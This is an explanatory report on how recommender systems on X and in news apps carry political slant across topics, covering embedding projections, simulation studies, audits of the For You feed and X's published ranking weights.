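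The overlap is less worrying for two reasons. X's own embedding also learns from follow links, as El-Kishky and colleagues describe, so an accurate copy ought to contain whatever political information those links hold. Faverjon and colleagues also found left and right dimensions in a recommender that learned from shared websites and used no follow links. There is therefore good evidence that X's system contains a political direction, but the figure of 0.887 is probably not accurate to three decimal places.

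Age and gender do not explain the left-right direction. An account's position on it had a rank correlation of only 0.172 with its position on the age direction and −0.275 with its position on the gender direction. The correlation with popularity was stronger, at 0.404. The researchers also compared the directions themselves using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The similarity between the left-right direction and each of the other main attributes, including interest in news, was below 0.17 in absolute value. In this space, an account's interest in news is therefore almost unrelated to its political leaning.

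### Projecting the direction away

If leaning has a direction of its own, a platform could delete it. The operation is a projection, which flattens the space along one direction w and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

v′ = v − (v · w)w

The inner product v · w measures how far the account lies along w, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. (The weights in w must have a length of 1.)

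Suppose, for illustration, that a space has just three dimensions, for woodworking, news and left-right leaning, with left as negative. A woodworker has the vector (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) because other people with the same hobby lean right. Removing the third dimension changes the scores like this:

| Account | Its vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery teacher | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
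| Right-wing commentator | (0.1, 0.9, 0.6) | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Left-wing commentator | (0.1, 0.9, −0.6) | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The joinery teacher hardly moves. The two commentators, who had been far apart, now tie.

One projection is not enough to remove an attribute from a 256-dimensional space. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the repeated version of the method, explains that an attribute can leave traces along several directions, so a program can often still detect it after the strongest direction is removed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore found the best remaining left-right direction, removed it, and repeated the search until the best correlation fell below 0.194, the cut-off for distinguishing it from chance.

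Each projection also removes any other information that lies along the same direction, so repeating the process loses more of it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of the method with a single well-chosen projection for removing gender from word embeddings. The single projection hid gender about as well and changed the other relationships between words less. Fewer projections might therefore work on X's embedding too, although nobody in these studies tried this.

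Deleting data is not an obvious alternative. *LEGO* (2025), a paper on removing attributes from recommenders, points out that even retraining from scratch does not remove traits such as gender and age, because they were never in the training data. Political leaning is not recorded there either, so there is no column to delete.

### Less slant, same subjects

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then generated 50 account suggestions for each user, first with the original space and then with left-right leaning removed from it. The left-right spread of the suggestions grew, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.477, or roughly half a standard deviation. An effect of that size would make the average list after the change more diverse than about 68% of the lists before it. Removing left-right leaning also changed the suggestions more than removing any other attribute they tried, so leaning had a real influence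 on what the reconstructed recommender suggested.

The mix of topics stayed much the same. The researchers sorted the accounts' recent posts into 19 topics and found that the mixes before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.948, where 1 means identical. News is the most discussed topic among these accounts, so even two unrelated lists might score fairly high. But the match between users' interest in news and that of the accounts suggested to them also barely changed (d = −0.009).

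However, the flattened space carried 20.6% less information about which suggestions X had made. Some loss was unavoidable if X's suggestions follow political lines, since a system that ignores those lines will predict the suggestions less well. No users saw the new suggestions, so it is unknown whether they would have liked them less.

The results suggest that a platform can largely separate a recommendation's political side from its topic, at least for account suggestions among politically interested people in France. A company could therefore stop the woodworker's hobby from pulling them toward one party's commentators without taking away any joinery. In the invented example, though, the right-wing commentator loses 0.24 and the left-wing one gains 0.24, so the woodworker gets as much politics as before, from both sides. To remove election posts altogether, the platform would have to turn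 down a different direction, interest in politics. Users cannot make either change themselves, because only the company can edit the embedding. It may have legal reasons to do so, since European data-protection law restricts processing that reveals political opinions.

Diversity rose when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed political information and fell when Faverjon and colleagues did, probably because of what was left to recommend. Among websites, a few large mainstream outlets appeal to almost everyone, and they replaced the partisan sites. Among accounts, there may be none with such broad appeal, so accounts from the other side that post about the same subjects could move up instead. The experiments also differed in the number of recommendations, with ten in one and 50 in the other.

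Recommendations with a wider left-right spread are not necessarily more moderate. Hostility to elites has its own direction in X's space, and it may well remain after the removal. A far-left user could then be recommended far-right accounts that share that hostility, which would count as a large gain in left-right diversity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note evidence that more diverse recommendations can sometimes increase affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people who support the other side.

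Even if a recommender contains a political direction, its suggestions may be no more one-sided than the choices people would make without it. Duskin and West (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, ran test accounts on Twitter in 2022 that started by following American politicians from the left or the right. Accounts that then accepted "Who to follow" suggestions ended up in tightly knit groups that resembled echo chambers in structure, but their networks were less politically uniform than those of accounts that grew through social endorsement.

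### From suggested accounts to suggested posts

An account suggestion can bring politics into a woodworker's feed only if the woodworker follows the account, which makes its posts candidates for the feed. Neither study examined how X recommends posts from accounts the woodworker does not follow. El-Kishky and colleagues describe embeddings that cover tweets as well as users, so a similar political direction in post recommendations is plausible. But the transformer that ranks posts in X's newer code could pick up political patterns that no single direction captures, so removing a direction might achieve less than it did in the reconstruction.

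The accounts in the reconstruction were also far from typical. Half of them had more than about 8,000 followers, and 30% carried the old blue tick that Twitter gave to public figures, journalists and organisations. The left-right direction came from the minority with known positions, all of whom followed at least three members of parliament. Such people give a recommender plenty of political behaviour to learn from. Every account in the space has a left-right position, even one that follows only furniture makers, but that account's position would depend on who else follows those furniture makers and might be close to the middle.

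Faverjon and colleagues, like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, measured how political behaviour rather than hobbies affects an embedding. Neither group tested whether interest in a hobby leads to political recommendations. Doing so would require accounts whose only signal is the hobby.

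## News recommenders that carry a slant from one topic to another

Suppose someone likes liberal articles on immigration and conservative articles on abortion. If this person mostly reads about immigration, a news app may start offering them liberal articles on abortion too. Shivaram, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation*, call this cross-topic political homogenisation. It is a form of political spillover in which a slant carries over, rather than an interest in politics. X's embeddings picked up political leaning from many users' behaviour, but a content-based news recommender can carry a slant across topics using one reader's history and the words in the articles.

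### How one phrase misleads a recommender

Partisan outlets tend to criticise the other side whatever the subject. Liberal articles on many topics therefore contain phrases such as "far right", and conservative ones contain phrases such as "radical left".

In an invented example, a reader has rated 90 articles on immigration and 10 on abortion. Half the articles on each topic are liberal and half are conservative. The phrase "far right" appears in 40% of the liberal articles and in none of the conservative ones.

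| Articles containing "far right" | Number | Reader's response |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal articles on immigration | 18 | Liked |
| Liberal articles on abortion | 2 | Disliked |

The reader liked 18 of the 20 articles that contain the phrase, so a recommender that relied on the phrase alone would predict a 90% chance that the reader will like the next one. But if that article is about abortion, the reader will almost certainly dislike it.

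A simple text model gives each word a single weight, whatever the article is about, so it cannot learn that "far right" is a good sign in one topic and a bad sign in another. A more flexible model could learn the exception, but here it would have only two articles to learn it from.

### Simulated readers with mixed views

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021), in *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, found this kind of homogenisation in simulations. They collected more than 900,000 articles from 41 American news sources between September 2019 and August 2020. They gave each article its source's rating from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The simulations used 40,000 of these articles, divided equally among the five ratings and covering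 14 political topics.

The simulated readers came in nine types, based on a Pew Research Center survey of American political opinion. One type, the "devout and diverse", leans right on most issues but left on race, welfare and health care. For one such reader, a moderately liberal article on health care had an appeal of 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for a very conservative one. On abortion, the same reader preferred moderately conservative articles.

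Each reader started with 50 rated articles on every topic. A recommender then offered 1,000 more, one at a time, and updated itself after each response. The content-based version learned a weight for each word from that reader's ratings, while the collaborative version used matrix factorisation across all the readers. Liu and colleagues compared both with an "oracle" recommender that had access to the readers' true preferences. They set the oracle to achieve a similar click rate. If a recommender showed a reader fewer liberal articles than the oracle did, the reader's tastes could not explain the gap.

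Both recommenders showed devout and diverse readers too few left-leaning articles on race, welfare and health care. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect in the content-based system to words that topics share. "Baby" was associated with conservative articles on both abortion and health care, so a reader who liked conservative articles on abortion could be shown conservative articles on health care. "Socialist" linked taxes and welfare in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but they did not remove these words to check whether the effect disappeared.

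The collaborative system made the same mistake because it relied on other readers' preferences. It grouped the devout and diverse with larger conservative groups, whose members preferred right-leaning articles on race and welfare as well. Changing how a recommender handles partisan words would not fix this.

The two systems made opposite errors for "country first conservatives", who are especially conservative on immigration. For every 1,000 articles it recommended, the content-based system showed them 113 more very conservative immigration articles than the oracle did. Words such as "illegal" and "undocumented" separate the two sides' immigration coverage so clearly that the system learned this preference quickly and kept reinforcing it. The collaborative system showed too few of these articles because it grouped these readers with more typical conservatives.

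### When one topic dominates the reader's history

The readers in those simulations began with equal numbers of articles on every topic. Shivaram and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a recommender has plenty of data on one topic and very little on another, as happens when a new issue enters the news.

They drew 100,000 articles from the same collection, leaving out neutral sources, and grouped them into topics by their wording. They chose 45 pairs of topics at random. In each pair, the simulated reader liked liberal articles on one topic and conservative articles on the other. The majority topic supplied 90% of the training articles and the minority topic 10%, often fewer than 100 articles. The recommender received no topic labels. The test articles came equally from both topics and were balanced between liberal and conservative, so random guessing would be right about half the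 time.

The main baseline used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each word into an embedding. An attention layer then gave every word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and took the weighted average of the embeddings. The recommender used this average, the article's vector, to predict whether the reader would like the article. A word with a large weight therefore had a large influence on the prediction.

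On the minority topic, the baseline was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Shivaram and colleagues also trained a separate model on only the same minority-topic articles, and it was right 59.6% of the time, so a lack of examples alone doesn't explain the baseline's result. Adding nine times as many articles on another topic had made the predictions worse, which is strong evidence that the reader's preferences on the majority topic were interfering.

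UNBERT, an existing news recommender also tested in the study, was right only 44.7% of the time on the minority topic. A score below 50% suggests the system was applying the wrong slant rather than guessing. However, UNBERT used only headlines, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

### Two ways to weaken the carry-over

One remedy penalises the recommender for paying attention to words that signal partisanship on many topics. Shivaram and colleagues selected the 200 words that best distinguished liberal from conservative articles across the whole collection. They then trained the recommender to minimise this loss for each article:

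L = (1 − α) · bce(y, ŷ) + α · (1/R) Σⱼ σ(u · rⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the reader liked the article and 0 if not, and ŷ is the predicted probability of a like. Binary cross-entropy (bce) is small for accurate predictions and large for confident mistakes. The article's vector is u, and rⱼ is the embedding of the j-th of R = 200 partisan words. The function σ converts each inner product of u and rⱼ into a number between 0 and 1. The last part of the formula averages these numbers to measure the article vector's similarity to the partisan words, and α sets the weight of that average.

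Suppose two sets of attention weights predict a reader's response equally well, each with a cross-entropy of 0.60. The set that relies on "far right" has an average similarity of 0.8 to the partisan words, while the set that relies on "visa" has a similarity of 0.3. With α at 0.1, the losses are 0.62 and 0.57, so training favours the weights that rely on "visa".

The penalty depends on a good list of words. The published sample includes "socialist", "radical" and "Giuliani", which suit the purpose. But it also includes "abortion", which the recommender should take into account for a reader whose preferences on abortion differ from their preferences on other topics.

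The other remedy needs no list. During training, the system hides a word from an article's headline and also has to judge whether a candidate word came from that headline. The loss becomes:

L = (1 − α) · bce(y, ŷ) + α · bce(yₕ, ŷₕ)

The added term measures errors on the headline task, where yₕ is 1 if the candidate word came from the headline. Headline words usually reflect an article's particular subject, so the task encourages the recommender to keep information about that subject in the article's vector. Shivaram and colleagues also combined the two remedies.

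| Recommender | Accuracy on majority topic | Accuracy on minority topic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with attention | 68.2% | 49.8% |
| Penalty on partisan words | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| Headline-word task | 69.3% | 53.1% |
| Both remedies | 68.7% | 55.2% |
| Separate model for each topic | 70.1% | 59.6% |

Together, the remedies raised accuracy on the minority topic by about 5 percentage points without reducing accuracy on the majority topic. This closed a little over half the gap to the separate models. The recommender was still wrong about 45% of the time on the minority topic, so a reader would barely notice the improvement in any one session.

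The gains tended to be largest when two topics shared a moderate amount of partisan vocabulary. Topics with little in common had few words that could carry the slant between them, and topics with very similar vocabulary were hard to tell apart. This pattern comes from only 20 pairs and varied a good deal, but it suggests that shared partisan wording would rarely link joinery to election news.

### Opposing views and larger language models

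Later research has mostly pursued other goals. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used the same article collection and the same method of simulating readers, but tried to show people views they disagree with. Its system splits each article's embedding into a part that predicts political leaning and a part that does not. It averages the political part over the articles a person has read, then measures the distance from that average to each of nine typical readers, one for each Pew type. Those nine distances are the person's political coordinates. The system recommends articles liked by people whose coordinates differ most from the reader's, and by those people's close neighbours.

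In a test with 1,000 simulated readers, this increased the political variety of recommendations from 0.50 to 0.70, where 1 means an equal share of all five ratings. The expected click rate fell from 64% under ordinary collaborative filtering to 41%. The system does not solve the problem that Shivaram and colleagues studied. If it worked perfectly, someone who likes liberal articles on immigration and conservative ones on abortion would see a wider range of views, but would receive conservative articles on immigration and liberal ones on abortion.

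The ordinary collaborative system that Earl and colleagues used for comparison provides further evidence of homogenisation. On a given topic, its recommendations to devout and diverse readers differed from what they had already read by an average of 1.42 points on the scale from −2 to +2. For core conservatives, whose views are more uniform, the difference was 0.82. This only partly replicates the 2021 study, because the simulated readers followed the same assumptions in both.

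Earl and colleagues also object to removing partisan information, which Shivaram and colleagues tried to do and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did with X's embeddings. If outlets on one side publish most of the coverage of a topic, a recommender that cannot detect political leaning may still offer a one-sided selection, even when the wording is neutral.

Larger language models could reduce cross-topic homogenisation or make it worse. They can often identify an article's position on a particular issue, which would let a recommender track a reader's views on each issue separately. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) reports a simulation that used such position labels to reorder news recommendations. Political diversity rose and precision fell slightly. The simulation did not test whether the labels helped readers with mixed views.

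Language models have learned which opinions usually go together. Lee and colleagues found that these models can infer people's party from posts that are not about politics. A recommender built on such a model might predict a reader's view on abortion from their view on immigration, even if articles on the two topics shared no partisan phrases.

Chatbots can also carry a slant from one topic to another. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT invented users' views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked eight questions about other subjects. The answers tended to follow the politics those views implied. Answers for the Republican-leaning user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic-leaning user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small. It also does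 not show how ChatGPT would respond to mixed views, because each invented user agreed with one party on all four issues. The effect may also depend on the model. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared 13 models and found that some responded more to users' stated opinions and others to labels describing their identity.

Language models also favour some kinds of content over others when they rank it. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, had three models repeatedly choose ten social media posts out of 100, with no information about any reader. The models favoured polarised posts even when simply told to rank them. In a follow-up, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used posts by people whose politics were known from a survey. Given only the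 text, the models chose too many posts by people on the left and right and too few by centrists. In an app that uses such a model, researchers would have to separate this general slant from any slant carried over from a reader's history.

Standard evaluations of news recommenders may miss a political slant. *A Survey on LLM-based News Recommender Systems* (2025) compares recommenders and measures how varied their recommendations are in category and sentiment, but not in political leaning. A system could score well by mixing sport, business and politics while showing only one side of every political issue.

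### How much the simulations prove

The simulations show that common recommendation methods can carry a slant from one topic to another, but not how often this happens to real people. The simulated readers respond to an article's topic and its outlet's leaning, but real readers may click because of a photograph, a familiar columnist or a local connection. The outlet's rating is also only a rough guide to the slant of any single article. Most of the articles were not opinion pieces, and a moderately liberal outlet's report on a court ruling may differ little from a moderately conservative one's.

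In the experiment with 45 topic pairs, every reader had opposite preferences on the two topics, so carrying a slant from one to the other was always a mistake. For someone who is liberal on both immigration and abortion, inferring one slant from the other would be correct and useful. Shivaram and colleagues did not report how their remedies would affect such readers. According to the Pew figures that Earl and colleagues used, the devout and diverse make up about 8% of Americans, although several other types also have mixed views on some issues. A company that judged its recommender by total clicks might therefore have little reason to adopt the remedies.

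Both studies also concern people who already choose articles by political leaning. They are evidence that a slant can spread within political news, but not that an interest in a hobby can lead a feed to show political news.

In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct a news recommender themselves. In late 2021, 102 American voters used a research system that combined a content-based recommender with each person's stated views on 11 political topics. Everyone voted up or down on 30 articles. Half the participants could also use sliders to set the amount and political leaning of the articles on each topic. The sliders address cross-topic homogenisation directly, because someone can shift abortion coverage to the right without shifting immigration coverage.

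People used the sliders to change what they saw. Recommendations that began at a medium or high level of extremeness became noticeably milder for people with sliders and changed little for those without. But the sliders did not preserve political variety overall, which fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 for people with sliders and by 0.16 for those without.

Among people who started with a moderate range of views, variety fell less with sliders than with votes alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that feedback from votes alone had made the recommendations more uniform. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference only just reached statistical significance and was one of many they tested. They also measured variety across all topics together, so a fall could mean either that the recommender carried a slant from one topic to another or that people voted for the views they preferred.

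### What audits of news apps have measured

A direct test would need two groups of test accounts on a working news app. Both would read the same few conservative articles on abortion, and one would also read many liberal articles on immigration. If that group then received more liberal articles on abortion than the other, its immigration reading would be the likely cause. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019) used test accounts to study Apple News, so the method is feasible, but no audit published since 2025 appears to have run this test.

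The best-known recent audits examine pages that are the same for everyone. For *Apple News Continues to Show Left-Wing Bias* (2026), the company AllSides counted stories in two sections of Apple News over two weeks in October 2025 and rated 50% as coming from outlets on the left and 2% from outlets on the right. For *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026), it examined 218 Google News articles from November 2025 and found 73% from the left and 1% from the right. AllSides deliberately chose sections that do not depend on a reader's history, so its figures cannot show whether reading about one topic changes the slant of the news on another.

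*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, notes that older studies looking for personalisation in Google News and in Apple News's trending stories had not found echo chambers. This is some reason to doubt that news apps sort readers strongly by politics. But a reader with mixed views could still receive the wrong slant on one or two topics, even if the whole feed is not an echo chamber.

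Google Discover, the personalised feed on Google's mobile apps, would be an obvious place to look for slant carried from one topic to another. Ponsford (2026), in *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover*, cites an earlier finding that it supplied two-thirds of Google's traffic to leading British and American publishers. Most recent data on Discover come from firms that help publishers attract readers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Discover Update* describes one firm's comparison of the feed before and after a February 2026 change, based on a panel of millions of American users. The firm found a wider range of topics after the change but, in some markets, fewer publishers. PPC Land's *Google Discover gives 54 publishers exclusive profile controls in secret pilot* mentions another analysis of how news, video and advertising move through the feed, covering 42 million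 items. These analyses track which publishers and kinds of content gain space, but they don't measure how the political leaning of one person's recommendations varies from topic to topic.

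## Non-political accounts on X's For You feed

In October 2024, shortly before the American presidential election, Gillum, Corse and Tong of the Wall Street Journal set up new X accounts and selected only interests such as crafts, sport and cooking. They had the accounts log in at regular intervals and scroll through the For You feed, and used a program to classify posts as political or not. The Washington Examiner's *X algorithm shows users political content whether they want it or not* (2024) reports that they used 14 accounts. One had a Pennsylvania location and interests in parenting, baseball and painting.

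X showed the accounts more than 26,000 unique posts, not counting advertisements. Fewer than a third of these were political, but political posts made up about half of everything X showed them. Pro-Trump posts appeared about twice as often as pro-Harris ones. X has said that politics is only a small part of what its users see, which could be true of users in general even if new accounts are shown far more of it.

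### Half the feed from a third of the posts

A count of unique posts includes each post once, however often it appears. A share of the feed includes every appearance. If a fraction u of the unique posts is political, and the average political post appears k times as often as the average non-political one, then the political share of the feed is:

s = uk / (uk + 1 − u)

The average political post appeared at least twice as often as the average post about anything else. Political posts made up half of all appearances, so the ratio is 2 if they were one third of the distinct posts and about 2.3 if they were 30%.

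The Journal attributes this to X's algorithm showing political posts repeatedly. But a post can also repeat by appearing in several accounts' feeds. Suppose 14 accounts each see 100 different posts, half of them political, and each political post reaches two accounts while every other post reaches one. The political posts then repeat across the 14 feeds, even though no account sees the same post twice.

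| Type of post | Appearances | Unique posts |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 700 | 350 |
| Non-political | 700 | 700 |

A third of the unique posts are political and so is half of every feed, although no account has seen the same post twice.

If several accounts with different hobbies receive the same political posts, the hobbies probably have little to do with it. Some of the Journal's results fit this pattern. Every account received both a Harris campaign post mocking hecklers and a video of Elon Musk, X's owner, campaigning with Donald Trump. The Washington Examiner reports that 13 of the 14 accounts saw posts from a pro-Trump account called End Wokeness.

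### Popularity, promotion and the election

The overlap between the accounts fits a cold start, when the feed has little data on a new user, better than correlated tastes. The account interested in crafts, theme parks and running received the most political content and the one interested in science, music and travel received the least, which suggests some spillover from interests to politics. But one of the 14 accounts had to receive the most, and location may also have mattered, because the accounts were spread over five states, four of them election battlegrounds. To separate the effect of interests from those of chance and location, the reporters would have needed several accounts with the same interests in the same state.

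The election itself is another explanation. In October of an election year, people write more political posts and respond to more of them, so even a recommender that ignored hobbies would show more politics. The test did not include a quieter month for comparison.

X may also have promoted particular accounts. It often suggested Musk as the first account to follow, and Musk's posts appeared at the top of the test feeds more than anyone else's. Musk has more followers than any other user, so popularity could account for some of this, but the Journal had previously reported that engineers boosted Musk's posts in 2023 after Musk complained about their reach. A boost like that could put political posts in a craft account's feed even if X predicted nothing about the politics of people who like crafts. It would not explain why the Harris campaign's account appeared in the test feeds most often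 overall.

X's user base also changed after Musk bought the company in 2022. X reinstated thousands of suspended accounts, including many on the right, and its new policies dismayed many liberals. A recommender that learned from the remaining activity could favor right-leaning posts even if no one designed it to. Left-leaning users still slightly outnumbered right-leaning ones in a 2023 Pew survey, but the balance may have been different among the most active users. The Journal could not determine why X recommended any particular post.

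### Accounts that followed nobody

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran a larger test around the same election. Between 2 October and 19 November 2024, they collected 9.79 million posts from the For You feeds of 120 test accounts. Thirty of these accounts followed nobody. X requires new users to choose at least three interests, so a program picked the interests at random. The accounts never liked, clicked or replied to anything.

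The researchers gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed, since people are more likely to see them. For a feed of 500 posts, the weight at position r was:

p(r) = 1.009 · e^(−0.012r)

The formula gives the top post a weight of almost 1, the hundredth 0.30 and the last nearly 0, so the top fifth of the feed receives 70% of the attention. The 70% figure comes from research on how an account's views are spread across its videos on TikTok and YouTube, so it is only a rough guide to how far people scroll on X.

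Ye and colleagues then looked at the users whose posts the 30 accounts saw most and worked out how much of that group's exposure went to each political side.

| Users shown most often | Right-leaning share | Left-leaning share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| Top 50 | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Top 100 | 31.4% | 20.8% |

This supports the Journal's finding that new accounts saw more from the right. It does not confirm that half the feed was political, because the researchers classified users rather than posts. Users without a clear leaning received more than half of the top 20's exposure. Because interests were chosen at random, the results describe X's default feed rather than the effect of any hobby.

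The other 90 accounts followed news outlets and politicians from the left, the right or both sides. Those with one-sided follows mostly saw recommended posts by strangers on the same side, while those with balanced follows saw a roughly even mix. If X had pushed right-leaning users into every feed equally, the balanced accounts' feeds would probably have leaned right too. A few political follows seem to have been enough to change the default. None followed only non-political accounts, such as furniture makers or football clubs, so the audit doesn't show whether those follows would also have changed it.

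### How X's 2026 code scores a post

X has since replaced much of its recommender. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company published new code for the For You feed on 20 January 2026, after Musk promised a release every four weeks. X updated the code on 15 May. The code shows how a political post can now outrank a post about a hobby, but it cannot explain exactly what the test accounts saw in 2024.

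For each post, X's ranking transformer estimates the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

X gives positive weights to actions it wants and negative weights to actions that suggest annoyance. None of the 15 actions concerns the subject of the post. An election post gets no points for being political, but it can score well if the model predicts that the user will respond to it.

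The model also scores each post independently of the others, so the tenth election post gets the same score as it would have got alone. Later steps adjust the scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), which analyses the code as it stood in August, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps about 44%. This stops one campaign account from filling the feed, but it does not affect ten different people posting about the same campaign. Another step lowers the scores of posts that closely resemble others in the feed, which could reduce some of that repetition.

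X published the weights later, in a much larger release in August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). Social Media Today listed the main weights that month, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) gave the values from the official repository in early December.

| Predicted action | Weight in August | Weight in December |
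|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43 | −55.7 |
| Block the author | −31 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, X gave a reply a weight of 5, ten times that of a like. X raised the penalty for "not interested" at least four times between August and December, but it raised the weight of a like proportionally more. As a result, the number of predicted likes that a predicted "not interested" cancelled fell from about 86 to about 79.

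As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one user will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Reports are so rare that even a weight of −234 may have little effect on an ordinary post's score.

### Pressing "not interested" and muting words

Suppose a woodworker rarely likes election posts but sometimes argues with them. The example below uses invented probabilities and the August weights, and leaves out all other actions.

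| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery video | 4% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.013 |
| Election post | 1% | 1.5% | 0.10% | 0.037 |
| Election post, after feedback | 1% | 1.5% | 0.20% | −0.006 |

The woodworker is four times as likely to like the joinery video, but the election post ranks higher because of expected replies. These add 0.075 to the election post's score, compared with 0.01 for the video.

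Pressing "not interested" can help only if it leads the model to predict a higher chance that the woodworker will reject similar posts in future; it does not directly subtract 43 points from any post's score. Here the prediction for the election post would have to rise from 0.10% to about 0.16% before the joinery video overtook it. At 0.20%, the election post's score falls below zero, and the August code ranks posts with negative scores below every post with a non-negative score.

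The published weights do not show how much one press changes the prediction, or for which posts. The model might learn that the woodworker dislikes this author, this candidate, or politics in general. In an analysis of Twitter's 2023 code, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because users could improve their feeds by taking a little time to teach the algorithm. That works only if the model correctly learns what the user dislikes, and the woodworker's next angry reply could teach it that the woodworker is interested in the same kind of post.

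In the code that X released in May, a filter removes any post containing a muted word before the model scores it, so the post cannot appear in the feed, however many replies the model would have predicted. The code also removes posts from muted and blocked accounts before scoring.

The filter reliably hides posts containing the listed words but misses political posts that don't use them. One post that nearly all the Journal's accounts received accused Kamala Harris of cheating to win the presidency, but it did not contain the word "election". Muting "Harris" would have hidden it, but would also have hidden posts about a chair maker with that name. The woodworker would also have to keep adding words as new candidates and controversies appeared.

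Neither the Journal nor Ye and colleagues tested these controls. Both studied what X recommended to passive accounts, so their results don't show what a determined user could have removed.

### When an angry reply counts as interest

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how replies might affect what people see. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that recorded their For You feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed. The users also rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified the values each post expressed.

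The researchers then worked out which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed. For each person, they compared this ranking of values with the person's own ranking. A negative correlation would mean that the feed tended to favour values the person cared less about.

The posts available from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with users' values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their outlook. The values that the feed amplified had an average correlation of −0.150 with users' values.

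| What the researchers compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to had little relation to those values and, among Democrats, went slightly against them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Epstein and colleagues propose that replies had a disproportionate effect because X gave them so much weight. When someone argues with a post they dislike, the system predicts more replies to similar posts and shows them more of those posts.

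The study supports this explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers observed people's feeds without changing how often anyone replied. They had value labels for only 961 engagements by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the reply result depends on about 65 of them. The paper's figure for the weight of a reply, up to 27 times that of a like, comes from the 2023 code. Because the study covers posts from followed accounts, it does not directly explain why strangers' election posts reach a woodworker, although the 2026 code applies the same scoring formula to both kinds of post.

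Better evidence for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). Bier said the company knew that angry replies were bringing people more of it. X therefore gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

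The boost seems to have been smaller than that phrase suggests. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the user and the author follow each other. This quadruples the weight, but only for original posts. Bier gave no data on the reduction in ragebait. When X announced the change, Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quoted him as saying that the algorithm had been missing information about mutual follows, which made replies feel like "a battleground" full of strangers.

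The change helps friends' posts compete with strangers' posts, but it does not alter the weight on replies to strangers. It would not help accounts like those in the 2024 tests that followed nobody, because they have no friends' posts to promote.

A newer measure may affect strangers' posts more directly. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and that the code is designed to ignore predicted replies when ranking those posts. The public code doesn't include the final switch for this measure, so it may not be on yet. It might also miss many infuriating posts, because a politician's press release can start an argument without pushing people to reply. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (2026), Musk announced further changes in October to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

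### Whether users wanted the political posts

Replies are a poor guide to what people want, so for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American users. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

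Overall, people rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier.

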